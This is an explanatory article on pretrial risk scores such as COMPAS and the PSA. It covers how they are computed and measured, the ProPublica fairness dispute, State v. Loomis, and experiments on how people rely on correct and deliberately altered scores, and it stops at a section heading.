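# Reliance on pretrial risk scores when the scores are wrong: experiments with COMPAS and similar tools

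## Pretrial risk scores and what makes one wrong

A pretrial risk score is a number or category that estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. Court staff or software compute it from recorded facts such as age, the current charge and past convictions. A judge may see the score, along with other papers, when deciding whether to release the person or keep them in jail. American courts use several such tools, including COMPAS, a commercial product whose errors set off a public dispute in 2016, and the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which a charitable foundation developed and gives to courts for free.

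Pretrial risk scores are only moderately accurate, and clerical mistakes sometimes make them less so. Judges make the final decision, so the effect of a wrong score depends heavily on how people respond to it. Researchers have studied this mainly by showing laypeople defendants' profiles and scores and recording their predictions. Some have also tested whether committing to a prediction before seeing the score helps. Interpreting the results requires knowing what each experimenter counted as "wrong" and which measure of success they used.

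### The decision before trial

Jails in the United States book more than 10 million people a year, and these people usually appear in court within 24 to 36 hours, according to *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a study of the PSA in Multnomah County, Oregon. The judge must then decide what happens to them until the case ends, although nothing has been proved against them.

Each jurisdiction has its own rules. Under the federal rules, in the U.S. Code's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024), a judge can release the person on a promise to return (with or without an unsecured bond), release them on conditions, hold them for up to ten days so that other authorities can act, or detain them until trial. Release on a promise is the default. The judge may add conditions only if release on a promise alone would not reasonably assure the person's appearance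 or would endanger someone, and must then choose the least restrictive conditions that are sufficient. Possible conditions include a curfew, regular reporting to an agency and a ban on contact with the alleged victim.

A bail bond is a pledge of money that the court can keep if the person does not turn up. Federal judges may not set a financial condition of release that results in the person's detention, but in many state and county courts, people stay in jail because they cannot afford bail. Risk scores spread partly as an alternative to basing release on money.

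Federal law requires judges to consider the nature of the charge, the strength of the evidence, and the defendant's family ties, employment, length of residence, drug history, criminal record and past attendance at court, among other factors. A risk score covers a small part of that list.

Most tools predict two events, failure to appear and a new arrest before trial. *How the PSA Works*, guidance from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), counts a missed hearing only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar. It counts an arrest even when police issue a summons and take nobody into custody. Multnomah County's researchers counted only new arrests that led to a jail booking. The same conduct could therefore count as a failure in one study and a success in another.

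A record of a missed court date doesn't show why the person missed it. One person interviewed for *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool* (Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee, 2020) contrasted someone who runs away to Mexico with someone who is homeless and has no calendar or phone. The PSA treats them alike, though a reminder and a bus ticket might be enough to get the second person to court. Arrests are an imperfect measure of reoffending because they depend on police activity as well as on crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) therefore place more confidence in studies of missed court dates than in studies of reoffending in *Man and Machine*, their review of research on risk tools and judges.

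### From a record to a score

The PSA is easy to follow because its scoring rules are public. Lovins and Magnuson give the weights for failure to appear. A pending charge adds one point, and having any prior conviction adds another. One missed court date in the past two years adds two points, and two or more add four. A missed date older than that adds one. The total runs from 0 to 7, and a table converts it to a group from 1 to 6.

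The scale for new arrests has different weights and also uses age. Being 22 or younger adds two points, and a pending charge adds three. The current charge counts toward a separate warning flag for violence.

A 21-year-old with a pending charge, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year would score four failure-to-appear points, which means group 4, and seven new-arrest points, which means group 5. If the same person had been 23 at arrest, the new-arrest total would have been five and the group 4. Faddoul and colleagues object to this kind of sharp cutoff, where a birthday alone changes the estimate.

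Scorers use only administrative records. Under APPR's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), they may not use anything the defendant tells them, and if they cannot establish whether an out-of-state conviction was for violence, they leave it out of the violent-conviction count. A score can therefore be based on an incomplete history even when the scorer follows every rule.

Other tools produce a percentage. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, built one for their experiments using five facts about each defendant: age, type of offence, number of prior arrests, number of prior convictions and any previous failure to appear. They fitted it to the records of 47,141 released felony defendants. Of those defendants, 15.0% were rearrested before trial, 20.3% missed court and 29.8% did one or both, which Green and Chen call a violation.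 Their model uses combinations of the five facts that went with violations in the past.

The same risk group, on a scale of 1 to 6, can correspond to different rates of missed court dates in different places. In Multnomah County, 43.2% of people in group 6, the top failure-to-appear group, missed court. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) found a rate of 51.5% for the top group in two New Mexico judicial districts, and Faddoul and colleagues give 32% for Kentucky. Different ways of counting may explain some of the variation. Still, a judge who takes a 6 to mean that a defendant will probably miss court would be wrong in Multnomah County and Kentucky, where fewer than half did.

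### Three senses of a wrong score

Suppose a tool estimates that a defendant has a 30% chance of committing a violation, and the defendant then misses court. This is an outcome miss, meaning that the outcome was not the one the score rated more likely. It does not show that the estimate was wrong, because about 30 of every 100 people with a 30% risk will commit a violation, and this defendant may be one of them.

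A long run of cases could refute the estimate. If 45 of those 100 people committed violations, luck would be a poor explanation, because chance alone rarely moves the count more than about nine away from 30. A single violation is weak evidence by comparison, since it is only a little over twice as likely if the true risk was 70% as it is if the true risk was 30%. The judge doesn't have even that evidence at the hearing, because any violation would happen later.

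An altered score is one that an experimenter has changed or a fault has corrupted, so that it no longer reflects the tool's real estimate. This happens outside laboratories too. In July 2017 a San Francisco judge released a 19-year-old man, arrested for gun possession and parole violations, after a PSA report recommended release under supervision. Five days later someone shot and killed a photographer, Edward French. Prosecutors charged the released man and a companion, who both pleaded not guilty.

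KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017) reports that the head of the non-profit that ran the assessments said staff had miscounted the defendant's earlier days in jail. According to ABC7 News, the form was marked "no" instead of "yes" for a previous sentence served, and French's sister said the non-profit had told the judges that a correct form would not have led to a recommendation of release. A friend of French called it a one-point error, which fits the published weights. A past jail or prison sentence adds two raw points to the new-arrest total, which moves anyone below the top group up exactly one group.

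The man's jail history showed that this score was wrong. It would have been wrong even if the killing had never happened, and a correct score could have come before the same crime. KPBS notes that judges also have the defendant's criminal record and charge sheet, so in principle someone could have caught the error that day.

The current rules help with part of this problem. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) prohibits scoring by hand, "to avoid human error", and requires every report to list the result for each of the nine factors. Automatic scoring would not have prevented the errors in San Francisco, where staff entered the wrong information. The list of factors might have revealed those errors if a reader had compared it with the criminal record.

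The remaining sense of "wrong" is a contradicted assessment, meaning advice that conflicts with clear evidence the person already has. For example, several independent pieces of evidence in a file may point firmly to a suspect, while an AI system rates the suspect as very unlikely to be guilty. The reader can see that something is wrong without knowing how the system works.

People have a fair chance of spotting the error only when a score has been altered or an assessment contradicted. With an altered score, the chance depends on the size of the change and the defendant's profile. A reader of a short profile could not be expected to notice a change from 30% to 40%, but a change from 10% to 80% for a 45-year-old with no record ought to look strange. It also matters whether the reader can see the facts that went into the score. A judge who follows a sound 30% estimate for someone who later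 absconds is not wrong to rely on it, unless the file held useful information that the tool left out.

### Measuring the score and the person

Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that turn out right. Computing it requires a threshold above which an estimate counts as a "yes", and choosing that threshold is partly a value judgement about which mistakes are worse. Accuracy can also be high for uninformative predictions when the event is uncommon. In the Kentucky data that Faddoul and colleagues discuss, 14.8% of released defendants missed court, so predicting that everyone will appear would be right about 85% of the time, even though it would not help tell defendants apart.

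The area under the curve, or AUC, does not depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who missed court had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A coin flip would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking would get 1. The PSA's failure-to-appear scale reached 0.633 in Multnomah County, and Green and Chen's model reached 0.66. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an earlier review of six pretrial tools with values from 0.64 to 0.73. These tools rank people better than chance, but they give the wrong person the higher score in roughly a third of such pairs.

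AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people. Halving every percentage a tool produces would leave its AUC unchanged but make its estimates badly wrong. Calibration measures whether the percentages match what happens. A score is calibrated if about 10% of the people given a 10% risk go on to have the event, and likewise at every other level. But a calibrated tool can still fail to separate higher-risk people from lower-risk ones. A tool that gave all of Green and Chen's released defendants the same 29.8% would be calibrated for that group and have an AUC of 0.5. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, few validation studies report calibration figures. Without them, it is hard to judge how far to trust a particular percentage.

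For judging individual forecasts, Green and Chen used a reward based on the Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts. Write the forecast as a number q between 0 and 1, and the outcome as 1 for a violation and 0 for none:

Brier reward = 1 − (q − outcome)²

Higher is better. (Many authors use the squared gap itself, where lower is better.) A forecast of 50% earns 0.75 whatever happens. If the true chance of a violation is p, the average reward works out as

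expected reward = 1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

The middle term is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove. The last term is the penalty for distance from the truth, and it is zero only when q equals p. People who want to earn the most money should therefore report what they believe. Green and Chen paid participants five cents times the reward for each of 40 forecasts, for a bonus of at most two dollars.

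Influence measures how far a score moves someone:

influence = (final answer − own estimate) ÷ (score − own estimate)

An influence of 0 means the person ignored the score, 1 means they adopted it, and 0.5 means they moved halfway from their own estimate to the score. Psychologists call a very similar measure "weight of advice." Calculating influence requires the person's own estimate, which experimenters can record in an answer-first order, where people answer before seeing the score and may then revise. In a score-first order no such estimate exists, so Green and Chen substituted the average answer that other participants gave about the same defendant without a score. They also dropped cases where the score and the unaided estimate were less than five percentage points apart, because dividing by a tiny gap gives unstable results.

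Risk scores may influence people through anchoring, in which a number seen earlier shifts a later estimate. Anchoring is a suspect cause of influence because it can happen even when the number carries no information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several experiments that found anchoring among jurors and professional judges. But people may also move towards a score because they have good reason to think it is better than their own guess, and the influence figure alone cannot distinguish between these two causes.

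Overreliance means giving a score more weight than its accuracy and the user's other information justify. Researchers often use the term automation bias for following automated advice that is wrong. High influence is not always overreliance, because an influence of 1 is ideal when the tool is right and the user is wrong.

### A worked example

Suppose someone reads a defendant's profile and estimates a 30% chance of a violation, but the risk score is 70%. With an influence of 0.5, the person moves halfway, to 50%. The table gives the Brier reward for each of these three numbers under each possible outcome, and the average reward under two assumptions about the truth.

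| Forecast | No violation | Violation | Average if true chance is 30% | Average if true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (own estimate) | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 50% (after the score) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 70% (the score) | 0.51 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Moving to 50% lowers the reward from 0.91 to 0.75 if the defendant commits no violation, and raises it from 0.51 to 0.75 if there is one. Neither outcome shows whether the move was wise, because that depends on the true chance of a violation. If that chance is 30%, the score was wrong, and following it halfway lowers the expected reward from 0.79 to 0.75.

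Even then, the move will look good in the three cases out of ten where a violation occurs. An experimenter who scores answers against real outcomes therefore needs a great many forecasts to distinguish the harm of a bad score from luck. The participant is unlikely to notice the harm, since at Green and Chen's payment rates a loss of 0.04 on every forecast would come to eight cents over the whole session.

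If the true chance is instead 70%, the same move improves the person's result from 0.63 to 0.75, and adopting the score outright would have improved it more. The move breaks even when the true chance is 40%, halfway between the person's first and final answers. Whether an influence of 0.5 is too much or too little therefore depends on the true chance.

### Outcomes that nobody can observe

Calculating any of these measures except influence requires knowing what the defendant did or what the true chance was. People who stayed in jail until their case ended could not skip a hearing or commit a new offence in the community, and no record can show what they would have done if released.

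Studies of pretrial risk scores can leave out many defendants, including those not released before trial. Green and Chen began with 151,461 felony defendants and kept 47,141 after removing incomplete records, minors, people whose recorded race was neither black nor white, and everyone not released before trial. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024), which covers a county in New Mexico, excluded 9,901 closed cases, 16.6% of all cases opened, because the defendant had spent no time in the community.

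The detained people missing from the data include many with low scores, so their absence matters more than if they were simply the highest scorers. In Fulton County, Georgia, which held 13,965 people for their whole pretrial period, APPR reports that nearly 40% of those detained had one of the two lowest failure-to-appear scores, while about 10% of those released had one of the two highest.

Filling in missing outcomes by assuming that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same score can understate risk, because judges have information that the tool lacks. Suppose 100 defendants have identical scores, and a judge picks up on something real in the courtroom and detains 40 whose true risk is 45%, releasing 60 whose true risk is 20%. The risk across all 100 is 30%, but the observed rate will be 20%, and a tool fitted to those data will look perfectly calibrated while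 understating the risk of the whole group. If the judge was reacting to something irrelevant, such as a defendant's manner, the released 60 would be a fair sample and the assumption would hold. Researchers cannot tell from the outcome records alone which of these happened.

Researchers can partly work around this problem. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study of bail decisions by Kleinberg and colleagues. In their data, cases were assigned to judges at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore use defendants released by lenient judges as stand-ins for similar defendants jailed by strict ones. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, they had to try a range of assumptions.

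Supervision after release can make a sound score look wrong by changing what the person does. If a high score leads to weekly check-ins and the person then attends every hearing, the score will count as an outcome miss, even though the estimate may have been sound and the check-ins may have worked.

Experiments that use real cases have the same limits. Green and Chen could pay participants by results only because every defendant they showed had been released, so the payments measure forecasting skill only for released defendants. An experimenter who deliberately alters a score does at least know the exact size of the alteration, whatever the defendants went on to do.

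## COMPAS and the public dispute over its errors

COMPAS, short for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a commercial risk assessment tool made by Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. Agencies in several parts of the United States have used it for decisions about pretrial release, probation, prison programmes and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that its errors differed between black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. The company and several academics disputed the analysis. Many experiments on risk prediction have since used cases from the records ProPublica published.

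### The tool and its three scores

The full COMPAS assessment has 22 scales on subjects including criminal history, friends, leisure, attitudes, family background and money problems, according to Florida State University's *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (2010), a study for Broward County. Each agency chooses which scales to use, and Broward's pretrial staff used eight: four on criminal history and violence, and one each on unstable housing, substance abuse, education and work. About half of the information came from official records and the rest from an interview at the jail, sometimes held at 2:30 or 4:00 in the morning.

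The software used these answers to produce three scores, for the risk of a new arrest, of violence and of failure to appear. Each score runs from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The scores rank a defendant against a comparison group, so a 7 does not mean a 70% chance of the outcome. Broward also combined the three scores to set supervision, and a combined score of 8 or more led to a recommendation for electronic monitoring. The judge who handled first appearances began receiving the scores in March 2009. The Florida State researchers found it difficult to determine how much he relied on them.

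The researchers followed 5,575 people who left the jail before trial in 2009. The table gives results for those they could follow for twelve months. Each column sorts people by the scale meant to predict that outcome.

| COMPAS category | New arrest within 12 months | Missed court within 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 18.1% | 11.7% |
| Medium | 38.4% | 18.0% |
| High | 61.0% | 17.2% |

The arrest scale separated people well. The failure-to-appear scale separated low-risk people from the rest but did not distinguish medium from high risk, although the high group had only 163 people in it by then. The figures for missed court dates need caution because the records did not show whether a missed hearing belonged to the case that had put the person in the study. Another table in the study also puts the overall share who missed court within twelve months at 62%, which is impossible if no category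 exceeded 18%. The researchers recommended further work on the scale and noted that there seemed to be no earlier research validating COMPAS for missed court dates or pretrial arrests.

The public dispute did not address this weakness. ProPublica did not analyse the failure-to-appear score, and it did not count arrests for missing court as new offences. Its argument with the company was about whether people committed new crimes within two years of their assessment. That period can run well past the end of a case, but a judge deciding on release needs to know about the months before trial.

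### What ProPublica found

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes how reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched the scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. When they checked a random sample of 400 cases, 3.75% of the matches were wrong. For the main comparison, they used 7,214 people they believed had two years of follow-up. They counted any new arrest in that time as reoffending, except for traffic tickets and some minor local offences.

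The reporters then treated medium and high scores as a prediction that the person would reoffend, and low scores as a prediction that the person would not. They could then calculate three measures. The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but had a medium or high score. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who had a low score. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people with medium or high scores who went on to reoffend.

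| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled higher risk. Among those who did, white defendants were much more likely than black defendants to have been labeled low risk. ProPublica also found that black defendants were 45% more likely to receive a higher-risk score than white defendants of the same sex with similar ages, criminal histories and later offending.

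All the errors in the table are outcome misses. Even among people with low scores, 31% reoffended.

ProPublica's headline accuracy figure, 61%, is the positive predictive value (PPV) for the whole sample, meaning the share of higher-risk predictions that came true. The share of all predictions that came true, including low scores, is 65%, calculated from the same table. Later studies use the second figure.

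### The company's reply and the objections that followed

Northpointe answered with a 37-page critique. It mainly argued that a higher-risk score meant nearly the same thing for black and white people, since about six in ten of those who received one reoffended in each group. ProPublica's own figures, in the last row of the table, support this. The company also argued that ProPublica had ignored the difference in how often the two groups reoffended, and that this difference explained the uneven errors.

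Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), who had no stake in the product, reached a similar view in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* after reanalysing ProPublica's data for 5,278 black and white defendants. They used a test of bias from educational and psychological testing, which requires a given score to correspond to the same average outcome in each group. Among people rated high risk, 75% of black and 73% of white defendants reoffended. The figures were 56% and 53% in the medium group, and 35% and 29% in the low group. Race did not add a statistically significant amount to the prediction after they controlled for age, sex and the score. The tool also ranked people about equally well within each group, with an AUC of 0.70 for black defendants and 0.69 for white defendants.

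The rates match less closely for violence. Flores and colleagues found that 47% of black and 38% of white defendants rated high risk on the violence scale had a new arrest for a violent offence. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant after they adjusted for the score, age and sex.

They also objected that ProPublica had dropped probationers and parolees from its sample and kept defendants awaiting trial. The general and violent scales, they wrote, were designed for people under supervision after conviction, and COMPAS has a separate scale for pretrial failure. This is a fair point about the scales' purpose, but it applies at least as much to Broward County, which was giving all three scores to people awaiting trial.

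COMPAS rates risk as low, medium or high, and critics also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones, since a medium score is hardly a prediction that someone will reoffend. In its *Technical Response to Northpointe*, ProPublica replied that the company's own manual describes medium and high scores as the ones of interest to supervising agencies. ProPublica had also tried counting only high scores as predictions of reoffending, which lowered the false positive rates to 16% for black defendants and 5% for white defendants. It called this disparity starker. The ratio between the two rates did rise, from about two to about three, but the gap halved from 22 percentage points to 11. The stricter cutoff also missed more reoffenders. In the reanalysis by Flores and colleagues, 62% of black reoffenders and 80% of white reoffenders scored below it.

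ProPublica made at least one mistake of interpretation in its defence. It cited the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often reoffenders receive a higher-risk score than other defendants do. The ratio was 1.61 for black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants, which ProPublica took to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a black defendant with one. Its own table shows the opposite, since 59% of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63% of black defendants. The ratio measures how much a score should shift an estimate away from the group's overall reoffending rate. A higher score raised the estimate more for white defendants, but their overall rate was lower, so their estimate was still slightly below that for black defendants.

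Three years later, Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted defendants by assessment date and found a more serious error in ProPublica's two-year files. ProPublica should have removed everyone assessed too late for two full years of follow-up, but it removed only those who had not reoffended. The files therefore contain too many reoffenders, which inflates the overall rate of reoffending and the PPV. The false positive and false negative rates are much less affected, because each is calculated only among people with the same outcome. The error therefore affects ProPublica's main finding less than the figures its critics relied on, though nothing suggests that it reversed the comparison between groups.

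### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica and Northpointe measured different things, and both measurements were more or less correct. ProPublica grouped people by whether they went on to reoffend and looked at the scores they had received, while Northpointe grouped people by score and looked at whether they went on to reoffend. When two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool cannot produce equal results for both groups on both measures. Chouldechova (2017) showed this with a short equation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*.

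Take a group of N people and let p be the base rate, the share who reoffend.

1. The number of reoffenders is pN. The tool catches all but the share it misses, so the number of correct positive predictions is pN × (1 − FNR).
2. These make up a share PPV of all the positive predictions. For each correct one there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, so the number of false positives is pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
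3. The number of people who do not reoffend is (1 − p)N. Dividing the false positives by this number gives the false positive rate:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The equation follows from counting, so it holds regardless of how the tool works or what facts go into it. If PPV and FNR are the same for two groups, only p/(1 − p) can differ on the right-hand side, so the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate.

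Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people each. In one group 50% reoffend, and in the other 40%.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 400 |
| Reoffenders the tool catches | 325 | 260 |
| People with a higher-risk score | 542 | 433 |
| False positives | 217 | 173 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43% | 29% |

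The group with more reoffenders has more false positives and fewer people who do not reoffend, so its false positive rate is higher. A ten-point difference in the base rate has produced a fourteen-point difference in the false positive rate, even though the tool is equally reliable for both groups by Northpointe's standard.

With ProPublica's figures, the equation gives the false positive rates that the reporters found, 45% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Keeping the PPV and FNR of black defendants but substituting the white base rate of 39% lowers their false positive rate from 45% to 27%, which indicates how much of the gap the base rates account for. Most of the remaining difference arises because COMPAS missed far more white reoffenders. A tool that makes fewer positive predictions in a group will usually have both fewer false alarms and more misses there.

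A county could still set a different cutoff for each group to equalize the false positive rates, but a higher-risk score would then mean different things depending on race. The conflict would disappear if prediction were perfect, but no pretrial tool comes close. Because the base rates count arrests, part of the gap between 51% and 39% may reflect differences in policing. In that case, a score could match arrest rates in both groups while overstating how much crime black defendants commit.

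Which measure matters more depends on what happens to people with high scores. Chouldechova considered a simple policy that gives everyone above the cutoff a heavy penalty and everyone below it a light one. Among people who would not have reoffended, the difference between the average penalties for black and white people then equals the difference in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If a higher-risk score led automatically to 30 days in jail and a low one to immediate release, black defendants who would not have reoffended would spend an average of about 13 days in jail at ProPublica's rates, and white ones about 7. If a higher-risk score led to help with housing or treatment instead, the same imbalance would favor black defendants.

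Real judges do not follow such a rule, so a score's error rates do not directly determine how long defendants spend in jail. How much the imbalance affects defendants depends on how people use the score.

### Could untrained people do as well?

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested in 2018 whether COMPAS was more accurate than people with no training. They recruited 400 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (Lin, Jung and colleagues, 2020), each participant read 50 short descriptions of real defendants from the Broward County data. Each description gave the person's sex, age, current charge and numbers of adult and juvenile offences. Participants predicted, yes or no, whether the person would commit another crime within two years, and learned after each answer whether they were right.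 They did not see the COMPAS score. Their average accuracy was 62%, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

The company, equivant, responded within days. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* (2018) objected that the study had described COMPAS as using 137 inputs, when most of those items concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. It also criticised the lack of an independent validation sample. Outsiders cannot easily check how many inputs the risk score uses, because the company keeps its calculations secret. ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (2016), the article that began the dispute, had likewise described a set of scores derived from 137 questions. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, attempts to reconstruct the formula suggest that it is fairly simple, close to a weighted sum of a person's characteristics. If so, it is less surprising that people given a few of the most predictive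 facts came within three points of COMPAS.

Lin and colleagues suspected that the experiment had made the task unusually easy for people. Judges rarely find out what became of the defendants they released, and their files are longer and messier than a summary of five facts. The researchers ran four new experiments with 645 Mechanical Turk participants, who made 32,250 predictions. They asked for probabilities, paid participants more for accurate ones (the Brier reward), and converted each answer to a yes or no using a 50% cutoff. About half of the participants, chosen at random, received feedback after every answer.

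On the original Broward cases, participants who received feedback were right 64% of the time and those who did not were right 62% of the time, while COMPAS was again right 65% of the time. Dressel and Farid's result therefore did not depend on feedback.

The result did depend on the kind of event being predicted. In the original cases 48% of defendants reoffended, so someone who expected about half of them to do so was close to the truth. The second experiment used the same defendants but asked about arrests for violent crime, which only 11% went on to have. COMPAS was right 89% of the time, compared with 83% for participants who received feedback and 60% for those who didn't. The researchers had repeatedly told everyone how rare the event was, but people without feedback still predicted it far too often. The rates of most pretrial outcomes in the previous section are also well below 50%,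 so this result is more relevant to bail.

The 89% overstates how well COMPAS predicts, however, because predicting no violent arrests at all would have been right just as often. The researchers therefore also compared how well people and tools ranked defendants, using two sets of cases assessed with another tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R). Some participants saw only a person's age, sex and past arrests. Others saw a fuller description based on ten risk factors, including work and drug use. With the short descriptions and no feedback, people ranked defendants about as well as the tools did. The fuller descriptions made little difference to people's performance but improved that of statistical models. In one of these data sets, the half of the cases that participants with the fuller descriptions considered riskiest included 58% of the people who later returned to custody,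 compared with 50% for a random half, 74% for the LSI-R and 80% for the researchers' own model.

Brief summaries thus made people look better compared with models, mostly because they left out information that a model could have used. Even the fuller descriptions contained only relevant facts, so Lin and colleagues did not test whether people do worse with the irrelevant or distracting material in a real file. They suggested that others test this.

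These findings affect what an experiment could detect when it gives people a score, though they don't show how people would use it. If people reach 62% accuracy without help on the Broward cases and the tool reaches 65%, even a participant who copied every score would gain only three percentage points, and a study would need many answers to detect a smaller benefit.

### *State v. Loomis* and the warned judge

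Two months after ProPublica's article, the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on how judges may use COMPAS. The case concerned sentencing, where the person has already been convicted. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis drove the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for sentencing included a COMPAS bar chart that showed a high risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending.

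The prosecutor cited all three scores, including the pretrial score, which could have little bearing on Loomis because his case was ending. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision, and risk tools suggesting that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". The report containing the scores included a warning that they were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone went to prison.

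Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process. The formula was secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. He also objected that the score described groups rather than him as an individual, and that it took his sex into account. An expert witness added that the court did not know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin or from elsewhere.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge had given other, independent reasons for it. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote that judges may consider COMPAS scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether the person can be supervised safely in the community. Justice Abrahamson, concurring, added that a judge who considers such a tool must set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record.

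The court also required a written warning to judges with the scores, and it cited ProPublica's investigation in doing so, according to ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016). The warning must state that the formula is proprietary, that nobody has yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS rates minority offenders too high.

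This remedy assumes that a judge who knows the tools' limits will give a bad score less weight. Bradley quoted a law professor, Cecelia Klingele, who had written that people in the justice system are likely to misuse these tools unless they are "made fully aware" of the tools' limits, and the court took her advice. But Klingele described only what happens when people are unaware of the limits, and the opinion offers no evidence that judges who know them give bad scores less weight. Researchers later tested a version of the warning on people who were using COMPAS scores.

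At a later hearing, the trial judge said he had used COMPAS to corroborate his findings and would have imposed the same sentence without it. That may be true, but it is hard to check because he had seen the score before announcing any decision, so there was no earlier decision to compare with the final one.

A general warning is also the same on every report, so even a judge who takes it seriously cannot use it to tell which scores are wrong. In the earlier example of a reader with a 30% estimate and a score of 70%, a warning that halved the score's influence would make the final estimate 40% instead of 50%. That is more accurate if the true risk is 30%, but less accurate if it is 70%. To discount only the wrong scores, a judge would need information in the file that distinguishes them from the accurate ones.

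## Experiments that gave people COMPAS scores as advice

In 2019 Michelle Vaccaro and Jim Waldo published two experiments in which people saw COMPAS scores while judging defendants from ProPublica's Broward County data. The first used genuine scores, which did not make participants more accurate. Some of them also read part of the warning that *State v. Loomis* requires. In the second, Vaccaro and Waldo raised or lowered every score by up to three points, and participants' ratings moved substantially toward the altered scores. Studies that recorded people's answers before and after the advice help explain how both results can be true. All the participants were laypeople, and their answers did not affect any real defendant's case.

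### Genuine scores, with and without a warning

Vaccaro and Waldo drew 40 black and white defendants at random. They left out cannabis charges because people in a pilot had been unsure whether cannabis was legal. They recruited 225 people through Mechanical Turk and split them into three groups of 75. Everyone read the same 40 short profiles, which gave the defendant's race, sex, age, charge and criminal record. One group saw only the profiles. Another saw the COMPAS score next to each profile, before making their own judgment, with a sentence explaining that the software predicts whether a defendant will commit a crime within two years. The last group saw the score and a one-sentence warning that some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates minority offenders too high.

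Participants scored each defendant's risk and predicted whether the person would commit another crime within two years. The table shows how often the yes-or-no predictions were right.

| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Profile only | 54.2% |
| Profile and COMPAS score | 51.0% |
| Profile, COMPAS score and warning | 53.5% |
| *COMPAS without a person* | *65.0%* |

Neither the score nor the warning made a statistically significant difference (p = 0.146 and p = 0.149). The plausible range for the score's effect, calculated from its p-value, runs from a loss of about 7.5 percentage points to a gain of about 1. Participants who copied every score would have gained almost 11 points, so the experiment nearly rules out that people got much of the available benefit, but it doesn't rule out that the score did harm. The plausible range for the warning's effect compared with the score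 alone, calculated the same way, runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6.

The participants were not good at the task to begin with. About 46% of the black and white defendants in ProPublica's main comparison reoffended, so a person who answered "no" every time would be right about 54% of the time in a typical sample. Participants in the experiments by Lin and colleagues reached 62% on Broward cases without feedback, so missing feedback alone does not explain the poor performance. The sample had only 40 defendants, so an unusually hard draw may be part of the reason. The pay may not have helped either, since participants earned $1, plus $2 if they were right more than 65% of the time, and someone who copied COMPAS would have just missed that threshold.

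Vaccaro and Waldo write that the scores did not significantly affect people's assessments. Accuracy alone can't support that conclusion, because it would also stay the same if the scores corrected ten answers and spoiled ten others. *Algorithms in Human Decision-Making* (Vaccaro 2019), an undergraduate thesis on the same experiments, gives direct evidence that some answers changed. It reports that people who saw the scores made predictions more favorable to white defendants relative to black defendants. The warning about this problem did not significantly change the pattern.

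When Vaccaro and Waldo asked participants how they had used the scores, some said they had ignored them and others said they had relied on them heavily. Others said they had used them as a starting point or as a check on their own view, and no participant mentioned the warning.

### Scores moved by three points

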